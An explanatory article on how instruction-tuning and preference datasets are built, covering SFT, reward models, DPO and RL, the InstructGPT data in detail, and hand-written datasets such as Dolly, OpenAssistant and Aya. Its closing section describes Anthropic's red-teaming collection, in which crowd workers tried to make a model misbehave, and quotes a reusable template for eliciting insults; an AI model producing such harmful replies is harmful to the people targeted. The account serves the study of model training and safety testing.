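# How instruction-tuning and preference datasets are put together

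## The three kinds of dataset and what one record of each contains

Developers use instruction-tuning and preference datasets, which are collections of labelled examples, to turn a language model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The model is first pretrained on a very large collection of documents, mostly web pages, from which it learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which has learned only to continue text. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

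Post-training uses three kinds of dataset, all built around prompts. A prompt is the text the model receives, such as a question, an instruction or a conversation so far. In a demonstration dataset, each prompt comes with an answer for the model to imitate. In a comparison dataset, each prompt comes with two or more answers and a record of which one somebody judged better. A prompt set for reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a way to score the model's replies. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training.

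### What a base model does with an instruction

A base model produces a plausible continuation of its input, and a plausible continuation of an instruction is not always an answer. Instructions often appear in lists, such as exam papers and writing exercises, so another instruction may be just as likely to come next. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's base model GPT-3 a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more story assignments, none of which included a frog. When asked about the purpose of a list in some computer code, it wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one. Fortune (2022) gave a similar example in English, in which GPT-3 is asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and might well start writing more requests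 of the same kind.

Ouyang and colleagues chose their prompts to illustrate the point, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, so the problem was more that it was unreliable than that it lacked the ability. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes post-training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out by careful wording.

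Even when a base model answers a question directly, the answer may not be an attempt at a correct one. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers, each followed by an explanation of the mistake. They found such passages in a pretraining collection, including one on a common mistake in applying supply and demand. A base model that continues a question with a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake is following a pattern it learned in pretraining.

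This description fits the models of 2022 better than some later ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the base models of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family answer questions much as chat models do. It hypothesizes that the family's mathematical models do so because Alibaba included question-and-answer text in their pretraining data. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) makes a similar guess about why reinforcement learning worked directly on Qwen2.5 base models but did not converge on Meta's Llama 3 base models until they had been trained on demonstrations.

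Other developers mix the two kinds of data openly. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) include instruction data in midtraining, a late stage of base-model training on selected text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of mainstream models are trained this way. *FineInstructions* (2026) goes furthest, rewriting ordinary pretraining documents as instructions with answers, about three per document. The larger of its two datasets has about 300 billion tokens. A recent "base" model may therefore have been trained on many demonstrations before post-training starts, which makes it harder to attribute everything the finished assistant can do to the post-training data.

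### The training stages and the data each one consumes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the demonstrations. Software joins each prompt and its answer into one sequence, with a marker that opens the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. The model then goes on predicting the next token as in pretraining, except that only the tokens of the answer count. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, SFT adjusts the model's weights θ so as to make this loss small:

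$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term is the penalty for one token of the answer, and it is large where the model gave that token a low probability. The prompt appears only to the right of the bar, so the model conditions on it but is not trained to write it. Chan and colleagues also attach some importance to the markers, because pretraining text should not contain them and a successful answer always follows the assistant's marker in the demonstrations. The marker therefore becomes a cue for a successful answer.

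*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists several weaknesses of imitation. The loss does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym. It rewards the model for imitating every demonstration, including poor ones. When the model is in use, it has to continue from its own earlier words, which can drift away from anything in the demonstrations.

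Comparisons avoid some of these problems because they apply to whole answers and can use the model's own output. The older way of using them is to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. A pairwise loss trains it to give the preferred answer a higher number than the other one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model being trained as an assistant then writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The dataset for this step can be just a list of prompts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) subtract a penalty when the model moves far from its starting point, partly because the reward model's scores are only valid for answers similar to those it learned from.

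Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out both the reward model and the RL. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) showed how to rewrite the reward model's loss in terms of the assistant's own probabilities. Training then works directly on pairs of answers and raises the likelihood of the better one relative to the worse.

In RL, the score can come from a verifier or a grader using a rubric instead of a reward model. A verifier is a program that checks an answer, for example against a known result. A rubric is a written list of criteria that the grader, often another language model, uses to mark the answer. Most of the Olmo 3 assistants go through SFT, DPO and RL in that order, with a separate dataset for each. This order is customary but not required. One experimental variant goes straight from the base model to RL with a verifier.

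### One prompt as five records

Take an invented prompt: "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05. How long does the journey take? Explain it to a ten-year-old." Four possible answers, also invented, are:

- A: "From 9:40 to 12:40 is 3 hours. From 12:40 to 13:05 is another 25 minutes. So the journey takes 3 hours and 25 minutes."
- B: "3 hours and 25 minutes."
- C: "13 take away 9 is 4, and 40 take away 5 is 35. So the journey takes 4 hours and 35 minutes."
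- D: "How long would it take if the train left at 10:15?"

| Record | What it holds besides the prompt | Training that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Answer A | SFT |
| Ranking | All four answers and their order: A, B, C, D | Reward model |
| Preference pair | Chosen: A. Rejected: C | DPO or reward model |
| RL prompt with a verifier | The result "3 hours 25 minutes" and a program that looks for it in the answer | RL |
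| RL prompt with a rubric | Three criteria: gives the right time; shows the steps; uses words a ten-year-old knows | RL |

All five records have the prompt in common and differ only in the label, which is whatever a person or program has attached to the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues therefore drew on one stock of prompts for their demonstrations, rankings and RL prompts.

The labels also differ in how much they record. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs. Ziegler and colleagues also showed people four answers but recorded only the favourite, which yields three pairs and leaves the other answers unordered. A single preference pair records only one comparison. It doesn't record the reason for the preference, so the model has to learn that from many pairs. In the pair above, C lost because of its arithmetic, but if the same chosen answer had been paired with B, the relevant difference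 would have been the explanation.

A verifier checks only one thing, but checks it exactly. Here it would give A and B full marks, although B answers only half the request. The rubric catches the missing explanation, but if its criteria count equally, B and C each meet two out of three, so a correct answer without steps ties with a clearly explained wrong one. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide how heavily to penalize a factual error.

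Developers can often turn one kind of record into another. A ranking can be split directly into preference pairs. RL prompts take more effort to convert. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wanted demonstrations of following precise rules such as "use only lowercase", but the best available set, from the open Tülu 3 collection, had about 15,000 prompts meant for RL with a verifier and therefore no reference answers. They had an Olmo 3 model write ten answers to each prompt, kept those that passed the check, and removed duplicates, which left 37,000 demonstrations. Rubric grades can also be turned into preference pairs for DPO. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) has a large Qwen model judge answers to real users' prompts and then trains a smaller model by DPO, with no RL stage.

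### Where the data came from before 2022

The first instruction datasets were largely adapted from older labelled datasets. Researchers in natural language processing had long published these for single tasks such as translation, sentiment classification or question answering, with inputs and correct outputs. According to NLP News' *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data*, instruction tuning added a description of the task in words to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

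Crowd workers created many of the older datasets from written instructions. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) reused these instructions as task descriptions. They collected the instructions for nine datasets, split them into single steps, and put them into a common format with a definition, things to avoid, and good and bad examples. The resulting dataset, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks and 193,000 input-output pairs. A small model given the instructions did 19% better on tasks it had not been trained on than one without them.

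Two other groups wrote instructions for existing datasets, in the form of templates. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, wrote ten templates for each of 62 public datasets and trained the model FLAN on the results. Up to three of the ten reverse the task, so a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment also yields requests to write a review. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, gathered 2,073 templates for 177 datasets through an open call that drew 36 contributors. They used part of this pool to train the model T0. In one of their examples, each row of the dataset has a premise, a hypothesis and a numerical label. A single template turns every row into a demonstration by inserting the premise and hypothesis into "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?"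 and converting the label into "yes", "maybe" or "no".

FLAN provides the best early evidence that the wording of the instructions matters. Wei and colleagues trained the same model on the same datasets without instructions, once with bare inputs and outputs and once with only the name of the task and dataset in front. Both versions did much worse on unseen kinds of task than the version trained with instructions. However, instruction tuning made performance on unseen tasks worse in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and even the full-size model gained little on tasks that already consist of finishing a sentence, where an instruction is nearly redundant. Ouyang and colleagues also observe that public datasets are biased towards tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification, whereas their customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

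Comparison data originated separately, in work at OpenAI on style and summaries. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a passage. With 5,000 of these choices, they trained a model whose continuations people preferred to the untuned model's 86% of the time. For summaries they used 60,000 choices, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspect that some annotators checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the models learned this shortcut along with the annotators' preferences.

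Each record in Stiennon and colleagues' dataset contains only a Reddit post, two summaries and a choice between them. They released 64,832 of these records. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model about ten times as large that was trained only on demonstrations, which were the posters' summaries. The smaller model had first learned to imitate those same summaries, and training on comparisons then let it write ones that people preferred. This evidence covered one narrow task, and Ouyang and colleagues later applied the method to requests of every kind.

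## The InstructGPT dataset, part by part

In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI did not publish the training data, but Ouyang and colleagues describe the data in enough detail for it to serve as a worked example. They give the source and size of each part, the rules for collecting prompts, and the instructions for the annotators OpenAI hired to write and judge answers.

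OpenAI built the InstructGPT dataset around GPT-3 and within a year had merged it into the training data for the first ChatGPT. At ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI (2022) explained that it had converted the InstructGPT data into dialogues and mixed them with new conversations in which annotators wrote both the user's part and the assistant's. For new comparisons, it took conversations between annotators and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled alternatives to it and had annotators rank them. The three stages of training stayed the same, so the older dataset is still a good example of how the parts fit together.

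### Why annotators wrote the first prompts

OpenAI wanted prompts from its customers, who sent text to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets other software use the model. These customers had learned to write for a model that only continues text. Ouyang and colleagues give invented examples based on real prompts. A customer who wants names for a baby types "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." for GPT-3 to continue. A customer who wants a summary pastes in the text and adds "I summarized the above as:". Customers rarely sent plain instructions, so OpenAI had few examples for training a model to follow them.

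OpenAI therefore asked its annotators to write prompts of three kinds:

- **Plain:** any task the annotator could think of, as long as the tasks were varied.
- **Few-shot:** an instruction together with several queries and their correct responses.
- **User-based:** a prompt for a use that somebody had described when applying to join the API's waiting list.

The applications were confidential, so a separate annotator read them and wrote general task descriptions without identifying details. The other annotators wrote their prompts from these descriptions.

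Few-shot prompts gave OpenAI several training examples for each instruction. One of the paper's instructions is "Give the sentiment for a tweet." Suppose an annotator adds four tweets, invented here, with their labels: "The bus was late again" (negative), "Best soup I've had all year" (positive), "My phone died at noon" (negative) and "We won!" (positive). Each tweet takes one turn as the open question while the other three appear in the prompt with their labels:

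| Training example | Labelled tweets in the prompt | Tweet left open | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soup, phone, won | Bus | Negative |
| 2 | Bus, phone, won | Soup | Positive |
| 3 | Bus, soup, won | Phone | Negative |
| 4 | Bus, soup, phone | Won | Positive |

In general, an instruction *I* with *K* queries *q* and responses *r* yields *K* examples. Example *i* has the prompt *x*ᵢ and the demonstration *y*ᵢ:

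$$x_i = \big(I,\ \{(q_j, r_j) : j \neq i\},\ q_i\big), \qquad y_i = r_i, \qquad i = 1, \ldots, K$$

The examples from one instruction contain nearly the same text in a different order, so the dataset's size overstates its variety. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compares several datasets and lists InstructGPT as having 14,378 instructions. That number matches the total number of demonstrations in InstructGPT's training and validation sets. The number of different instructions must be lower, because each few-shot instruction is counted several times.

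OpenAI trained its first instruction-following model on demonstrations for prompts that annotators had written, and released it for testing in January 2021. OpenAI then began collecting the instructions that customers typed into the model.

### How OpenAI collected customers' prompts

All the customer prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try out OpenAI's models by hand. OpenAI left out the prompts that customers' finished products sent through the API. Ouyang and colleagues explain that informed consent was easier to get on the Playground, where every time users switched to an InstructGPT model, a message warned them that OpenAI might train later models on their prompts. But people trying out a model may not ask for the same things as the users of a finished product.

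OpenAI then cleaned the collection. It treated prompts that share a long opening passage as duplicates, which catches the common case on such a page where somebody pastes in the same template many times and changes only the end. It also kept at most about 200 prompts from any one source, so that a few heavy users could not dominate. The paper's main text describes this limit as per user, but its appendix has it as per organisation.

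OpenAI then divided the prompts into training, validation and test sets by customer, so that no customer with prompts in the training set had any in the other two. A random division would have put near-copies of training prompts into the test set and made the model look better than it was.

Finally, OpenAI removed personal data. OpenAI's announcement says that human annotators did this for every prompt before it entered the training set.

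The limit of 200 prompts per customer seems to have mattered little for training, since customers contributed an average of 5.35 prompts each to the reward model's training set. That average implies about 5,000 customers. The validation set averages 28 prompts per customer, which implies a much smaller group of about 500 heavier users.

### Three training sets and their sizes

OpenAI used these two sources to build a set of prompts for each stage of training. The figures below exclude the stages' validation sets, which contain another 1,653, 17,887 and 16,185 prompts, respectively.

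| Training set | Annotators' prompts | Customers' prompts | Total | What annotators added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Annotators wrote 89% of the SFT prompts, 20% of the reward model prompts and none of the RL prompts. This difference is lost in general descriptions of the dataset. The conference version of the paper by Ouyang and colleagues mentions only "a small number of labeler-written prompts", which describes the SFT set poorly. The few-shot method partly explains the difference, because it multiplied the annotators' prompts but not the customers'. InstructGPT therefore learned to imitate answers mostly on tasks that annotators had made up, and was trained on customers' requests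 in large numbers only in the later stages.

The SFT set was small enough for OpenAI to train on it 16 times. The model began overfitting after the first pass, and its loss on the validation demonstrations kept rising. Ouyang and colleagues continued because people preferred the answers of models trained for more passes. They chose the final SFT model by its score from the reward model, which predicted people's preferences better than validation loss did.

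For the reward model, annotators first rated the overall quality of each answer to a prompt from 1 to 7 and filled in a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers to that prompt, and were encouraged to mark answers of similar quality as ties. Most of the answers came from SFT models, and some came from models already trained with RL.

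A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs:

| Answers ranked | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

The 33,207 prompts would yield 199,242 pairs if annotators always ranked four answers, and 1,195,452 if they always ranked nine. The full count lies between these two figures, and the number of pairs in the dataset is somewhat lower because OpenAI dropped ties.

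Ranking is a cheap way to collect pairs, since an annotator who reads nine answers produces 36 of them. But the pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, and each answer appears in *K* − 1 of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, 64 prompts at a time. A million pairs of this kind therefore contain much less information than a million separate judgments would. The number of prompts is a better guide to the size of the dataset. (The section on ranked comparisons gives the loss formula.)

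The RL set needed no work from annotators beyond the removal of personal data. During RL the model wrote 256,000 answers, about eight for each prompt. RL on customers' prompts alone lowered the model's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reduced these declines by mixing in text from GPT-3's pretraining data, with eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote.

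The whole process took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3 but about 20,000 hours of human feedback, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). Spread evenly over the 40 or so annotators, that would be about 500 hours each, or about three months of full-time work.

### What the prompts ask for

Annotators sorted the customers' prompts in the reward model's dataset into ten categories by use. The table paraphrases the paper's examples, which its researchers invented to resemble real requests.

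| Use | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write an advertisement aimed at parents |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Say who built the Statue of Liberty |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books |
| Chat | 8.4% | Reply as a sarcastic, reluctant chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Translate a sentence into Spanish |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a seven-year-old |
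| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is |
| Other | 3.5% | Look up a word on Google |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of a story in the prompt |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

Nearly half of the prompts ask for a new piece of writing, a task with many good answers. The RL prompts have a similar mix. About a quarter of the reward model's training prompts set explicit conditions, such as a maximum length, but only 0.4% set conditions about safety. Annotators marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive, compared with 0.9% of the SFT prompts, so the demonstrations included few examples of how to handle a sensitive request.

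Ouyang and colleagues link two of InstructGPT's faults to its training data. The model often accepts false assumptions in questions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, for example, it offered several theories. The researchers suspect that the training set has too few prompts containing false assumptions. The model also tends to hedge on simple questions, which they attribute to the rankings, because they had told annotators to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

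A small language-identification program classified more than 96% of the dataset as English. Ouyang and colleagues think the real share may be 99% or more, since the program makes mistakes. The rest covers at least 20 languages. InstructGPT could still follow some instructions in other languages, although it often answered them in English.

The demonstrations are short. Lengths in the next table are in tokens and include the validation set.

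| Source of the prompt | Demonstrations | Mean prompt length | Mean answer length | Median answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 12,845 | 437 | 38 | 18 |
| Customers | 1,533 | 153 | 88 | 39 |

The few-shot method produces long prompts with very short answers, because the prompt contains a series of solved cases and the answer may be a single word such as "Positive". Customers' prompts were about a third as long on average and had answers more than twice as long. The demonstrations total roughly 620,000 tokens, about as much text as several novels.

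### Hiring and checking the annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 annotators through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It chose them with a four-part screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, which could be toxic, sexual, violent or political, and ranked several answers to customers' prompts. Researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this last question to seek a team with a broad range of knowledge.

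The approximate pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers on flags and rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The final choice was partly subjective because the question about cultural groups had no right answer.

OpenAI gave the annotators written instructions for each task and a chat room where researchers answered questions. The instructions changed during the project. Annotators were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation of the models. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT usually does what a user asks even where this could cause harm.

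Two annotators who judged the same pair of answers agreed 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high for such a complex task, and note that researchers in the earlier work on summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time. They also hired a second group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and produced none of the training data. Members of this group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore does not seem to have made the annotators more consistent with one another, though it was mainly meant to find people who handled sensitive material well. Because of cost, most comparisons were judged by only one annotator, so the dataset seldom shows where a second person would have disagreed.

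Nineteen annotators replied to a voluntary survey. About three quarters of them were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Most said that the pay was fair, and about a third found the work repetitive. Less than half of the team replied, so the percentages are only a rough guide. (A later section discusses whose preferences such datasets record.)

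A reward model could learn the habits of the particular people who ranked its answers. To check, Ouyang and colleagues divided the annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the rankings of four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group in turn. The models correctly predicted the choices of unfamiliar annotators 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose rankings were in the training data and 50% for guessing. Two annotators agree with each other only about 73% of the time, so a reward model predicts an unfamiliar annotator's choice almost as well as another annotator's choice would. The check covers only people whom OpenAI had selected and instructed in the same way. The unscreened group provides a little evidence beyond them, because its members preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original annotators did.

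### Customers' prompts compared with public datasets

OpenAI could have avoided most of this work by using the public instruction datasets behind FLAN and T0, which recast older language-processing datasets as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by training the largest GPT-3 on each of them. For T0, they used the training data of its broadest version, T0++. According to *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, this version adds both the datasets used to evaluate GPT-3 and most of SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They cut the 96 million T0++ examples to 1 million to make the amount comparable to FLAN's 1.2 million. From each training run, they kept the version that the reward model scored highest, which in both cases had been trained on 896,000 examples.

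On prompts from customers who were not in the training data, annotators preferred InstructGPT's answer to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. InstructGPT had also been through RL with a reward model, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the data. The SFT model is a fairer comparison because, like the FLAN and T0 models, it was trained only on demonstrations. Annotators preferred the FLAN model's answer to the SFT model's 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8% of the time. The SFT model was trained on about 13,000 examples and the other two on nearly 900,000. More public data would probably not have closed the gap, because the FLAN model's score from the reward model stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

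Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the result. First, public datasets are biased towards classification and question answering, which make up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while generation and brainstorming make up about 57%. Second, it is hard for public datasets to match the variety of real users' inputs. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues took up to 30,000 examples from each dataset, which gives many examples of a limited number of requests.

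The test does favour InstructGPT. The test prompts came from the same web page as most of the training prompts, and many of the judges had helped produce the training data. On public tasks, InstructGPT did worse than a much smaller model. Wang and colleagues collected 1,616 language-processing tasks with written instructions and trained a model of 11 billion parameters on part of them. On 119 English tasks that it had not seen, it beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points on ROUGE-L, a 100-point measure of how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer. That test is also biased, because the smaller model had been trained on instructions in the same format and ROUGE-L penalizes good answers that are worded differently from the reference.

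A comparison from outside OpenAI used GPT-3 as the underlying model throughout. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) trained it on 50,000 examples from T0's data and, separately, on 50,000 from *Super-NaturalInstructions*. They compared both versions with an early InstructGPT that had learned from human demonstrations without RL. On the 119 public tasks, the *Super-NaturalInstructions* version scored 49.5, InstructGPT 40.8 and the T0 version 37.9. The researchers also had people judge the models' answers to new instructions written for a range of practical uses. On these, both versions trained on public data scored well below a GPT-3 trained on instructions it had generated itself, which came within 5 percentage points of InstructGPT.

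The advantage of OpenAI's data on users' requests therefore holds beyond its own customers and annotators, but not for every kind of task. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the most broadly capable model would train on both kinds of data. *Self-Instruct* offers some support. After GPT-3 had been trained on self-generated instructions, further training on *Super-NaturalInstructions* raised its score on the public tasks to 51.6, two points above the version trained on the public data alone.

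## Prompts written by hand

OpenAI could collect requests from its own customers, but most developers had no such source when ChatGPT appeared, so they asked people to invent requests. The writers usually get a short briefing, a list of task categories and some examples, then write their prompts in an empty text box. Ouyang and colleagues used this method for InstructGPT's plain, few-shot and user-based prompts.

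The problem with prompts written to order is that the writer doesn't need the answer. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) describes real users' prompts as hedging, wordy and informal, and links this to the users having real goals. People who write to order tend to produce shorter, tidier prompts on subjects they already know, and after a while they repeat themselves. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) found more variety in a million real conversations with ChatGPT than in the other popular chat datasets they compared.

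### Employees and annotators writing by category

Databricks, which sells data management software, had its own staff write training examples because of a licensing restriction. It had trained its first chatbot, Dolly, on Alpaca, a set of examples that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model. OpenAI's terms do not allow anyone to build a competing model from such output. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Databricks was asked most often whether businesses could use Dolly commercially, and they could not. The company therefore held a contest among its 5,000 employees to write a replacement dataset. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) describes a game-like process in which employees submitted examples and improved their colleagues' examples.

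Databricks employees wrote the Dolly dataset, which has about 15,000 prompts with answers. Databricks asked for eight categories of prompt, seven from the InstructGPT paper (including brainstorming, classification and summarization) and one free-form. For some categories, employees pasted in a Wikipedia passage for the prompt to refer to. They were told not to use any other website or any generative AI. Halfway through the project, they were also allowed to answer a colleague's question instead of inventing one. They had to rephrase the question, and to choose only questions they could expect to answer correctly. Choosing only such questions makes correct answers more likely, but it also steers people towards easy questions, and a rephrased question adds little variety.

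Databricks kept its guidelines short so that more employees would finish the task, and it admits that they may have followed the guidelines less strictly as a result. In its description of the dataset, it warns users "Caveat emptor". Databricks later deleted records in which the instruction and the response were identical. Argilla, which makes data-labelling software, set up a project in which reviewers correct any text in the records that is unclear or does not fit its category.

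The writers were also an unusual group. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Tech Brew that they worked in 40 countries but were mostly men at a technology company, with "very few doctors, very few musicians". Search Engine Journal's *Open Source Language Model Named Dolly 2.0 Trained Similarly To ChatGPT* reports that Databricks also acknowledges that some of the writers were not native speakers of English and that the Wikipedia passages may have introduced Wikipedia's biases into the dataset.

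Hugging Face's *No Robots* is a set of 10,000 prompts and answers from skilled annotators, with no machine-written text. Its category sizes look like quotas copied from InstructGPT. It has 4,560 generation prompts, 1,240 open questions and 1,120 brainstorming prompts, exactly the shares that Ouyang and colleagues found in prompts from OpenAI's customers. The remaining categories also match, except that *No Robots* has coding in place of OpenAI's "other" and ten extra chat prompts.

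Such quotas produce a realistic mix of tasks, but they do not affect the requests within a category. In the conversation that Hugging Face gives as an example, the chatbot has to play Bunny, a timid character with a stutter. The user then asks when the Library of Alexandria burned down, who founded Coca-Cola and when a musician's first album came out. The questions are unrelated to each other or to Bunny, and the exchange reads more like an exercise in staying in character than a conversation somebody wanted to have. Hugging Face left blank the parts of its description that cover the annotators and their working process, so outsiders cannot trace such prompts back to the annotators' instructions.

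### Volunteers building conversations and covering languages

Dolly consists of single requests, whereas people usually talk to a chatbot over several turns. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. The messages are arranged in trees. One volunteer writes an opening prompt, several others each write an answer, further volunteers reply to those answers as the user, and so on. Any path from the opening prompt down to a later message is a complete conversation. Volunteers take on one step at a time, so little work goes to waste when somebody leaves.

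The organisers asked for varied and challenging prompts. A volunteer continuing a conversation as the user could ask for clarification, change the request or move to another subject. Several people checked each opening prompt for spam and unsuitable content before anyone could reply, because dozens of later tasks might depend on that prompt.

Volunteers wrote so many opening prompts that the organisers held a lottery to decide which ones would receive answers. When the organisers published the dataset, 52,159 of its 66,497 conversation trees were still single prompts waiting in the lottery. Only 10,968 were complete, with an average of 8.4 messages each. Inventing a prompt takes much less effort than writing a good answer, which often required research, so the organisers awarded more points for answers.

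Kilcher and colleagues identify two biases in the result. Of the 270 annotators who answered a survey, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. A few very active people also wrote a large part of the messages. NLP News gives the language shares as 42.8% English and 31.4% Spanish, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute the amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community. They suggest giving volunteers a random Wikipedia page as a topic, so that the subjects would depend less on the writers' own interests.

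Aya, a project led by the research community of the AI company Cohere, recruited volunteers for the languages they spoke. In *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report 204,114 prompts with answers in 65 languages. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of these from scratch and produced the rest by editing existing examples. The organisers loaded about a million machine-translated examples into the project's website for volunteers to correct. The editing was partly training, because many volunteers had never seen an instruction dataset.

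Some volunteers still misunderstood the task. One person who made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic used an extract from a text as the prompt and the next part as the answer, with no instruction. A base model can already continue a text without post-training. Singh and colleagues note that a line asking the model to complete the extract would have solved the problem.

Aya set no quotas, so its coverage of each language depends on who contributed. Malagasy has 14,597 examples and Kurdish has 79. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote all the examples. Zulu and Sindhi had one writer each, so a model trained on this data learns what requests in those languages look like from a single person.

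The prompts contain local knowledge that translations of English datasets would lack. Singh and colleagues print seven examples, including questions about the Malay dish nasi lemak, the Igbo new yam festival and the number of nests in an Iranian pigeon tower. Six are one-line factual questions, and only the Arabic prompt is a larger task, requesting a poem of praise in a classical metre. Seven examples are too few to characterise the dataset, but they fit the general tendency of invented prompts to be short and easy.

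### Prompts written to provoke harm

Ordinary writers seldom think to ask for something dangerous, and InstructGPT's SFT set had few sensitive prompts. Developers who want a model to handle such requests well therefore employ red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected 38,961 red-team attacks from 324 crowd workers in the United States.

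The briefing told the workers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave a short list of possible topics. It asked them to be creative, to avoid obvious profanity and to keep to one topic per attack. Before starting, each worker wrote a sentence or two about their plan. The briefing also warned of upsetting content and encouraged workers to choose topics they could tolerate.

A worker then held a conversation with the model, usually of one to four turns. At each turn the model produced two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to find a harmful reply and Anthropic a comparison for its reward model. After the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic aimed nearly half of the attacks at a single model because it used those comparisons to train the reward model.

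Reviewers labelled a sample of about 3% of the attacks by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Another 916 attacks were attempts to extract personal information.

The collection has the usual faults of invented prompts. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of it. Anthropic paid for each set of five conversations, which gave workers a reason to save time, and some reused the template "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". Changing X and Y produces many prompts that all test the same thing.

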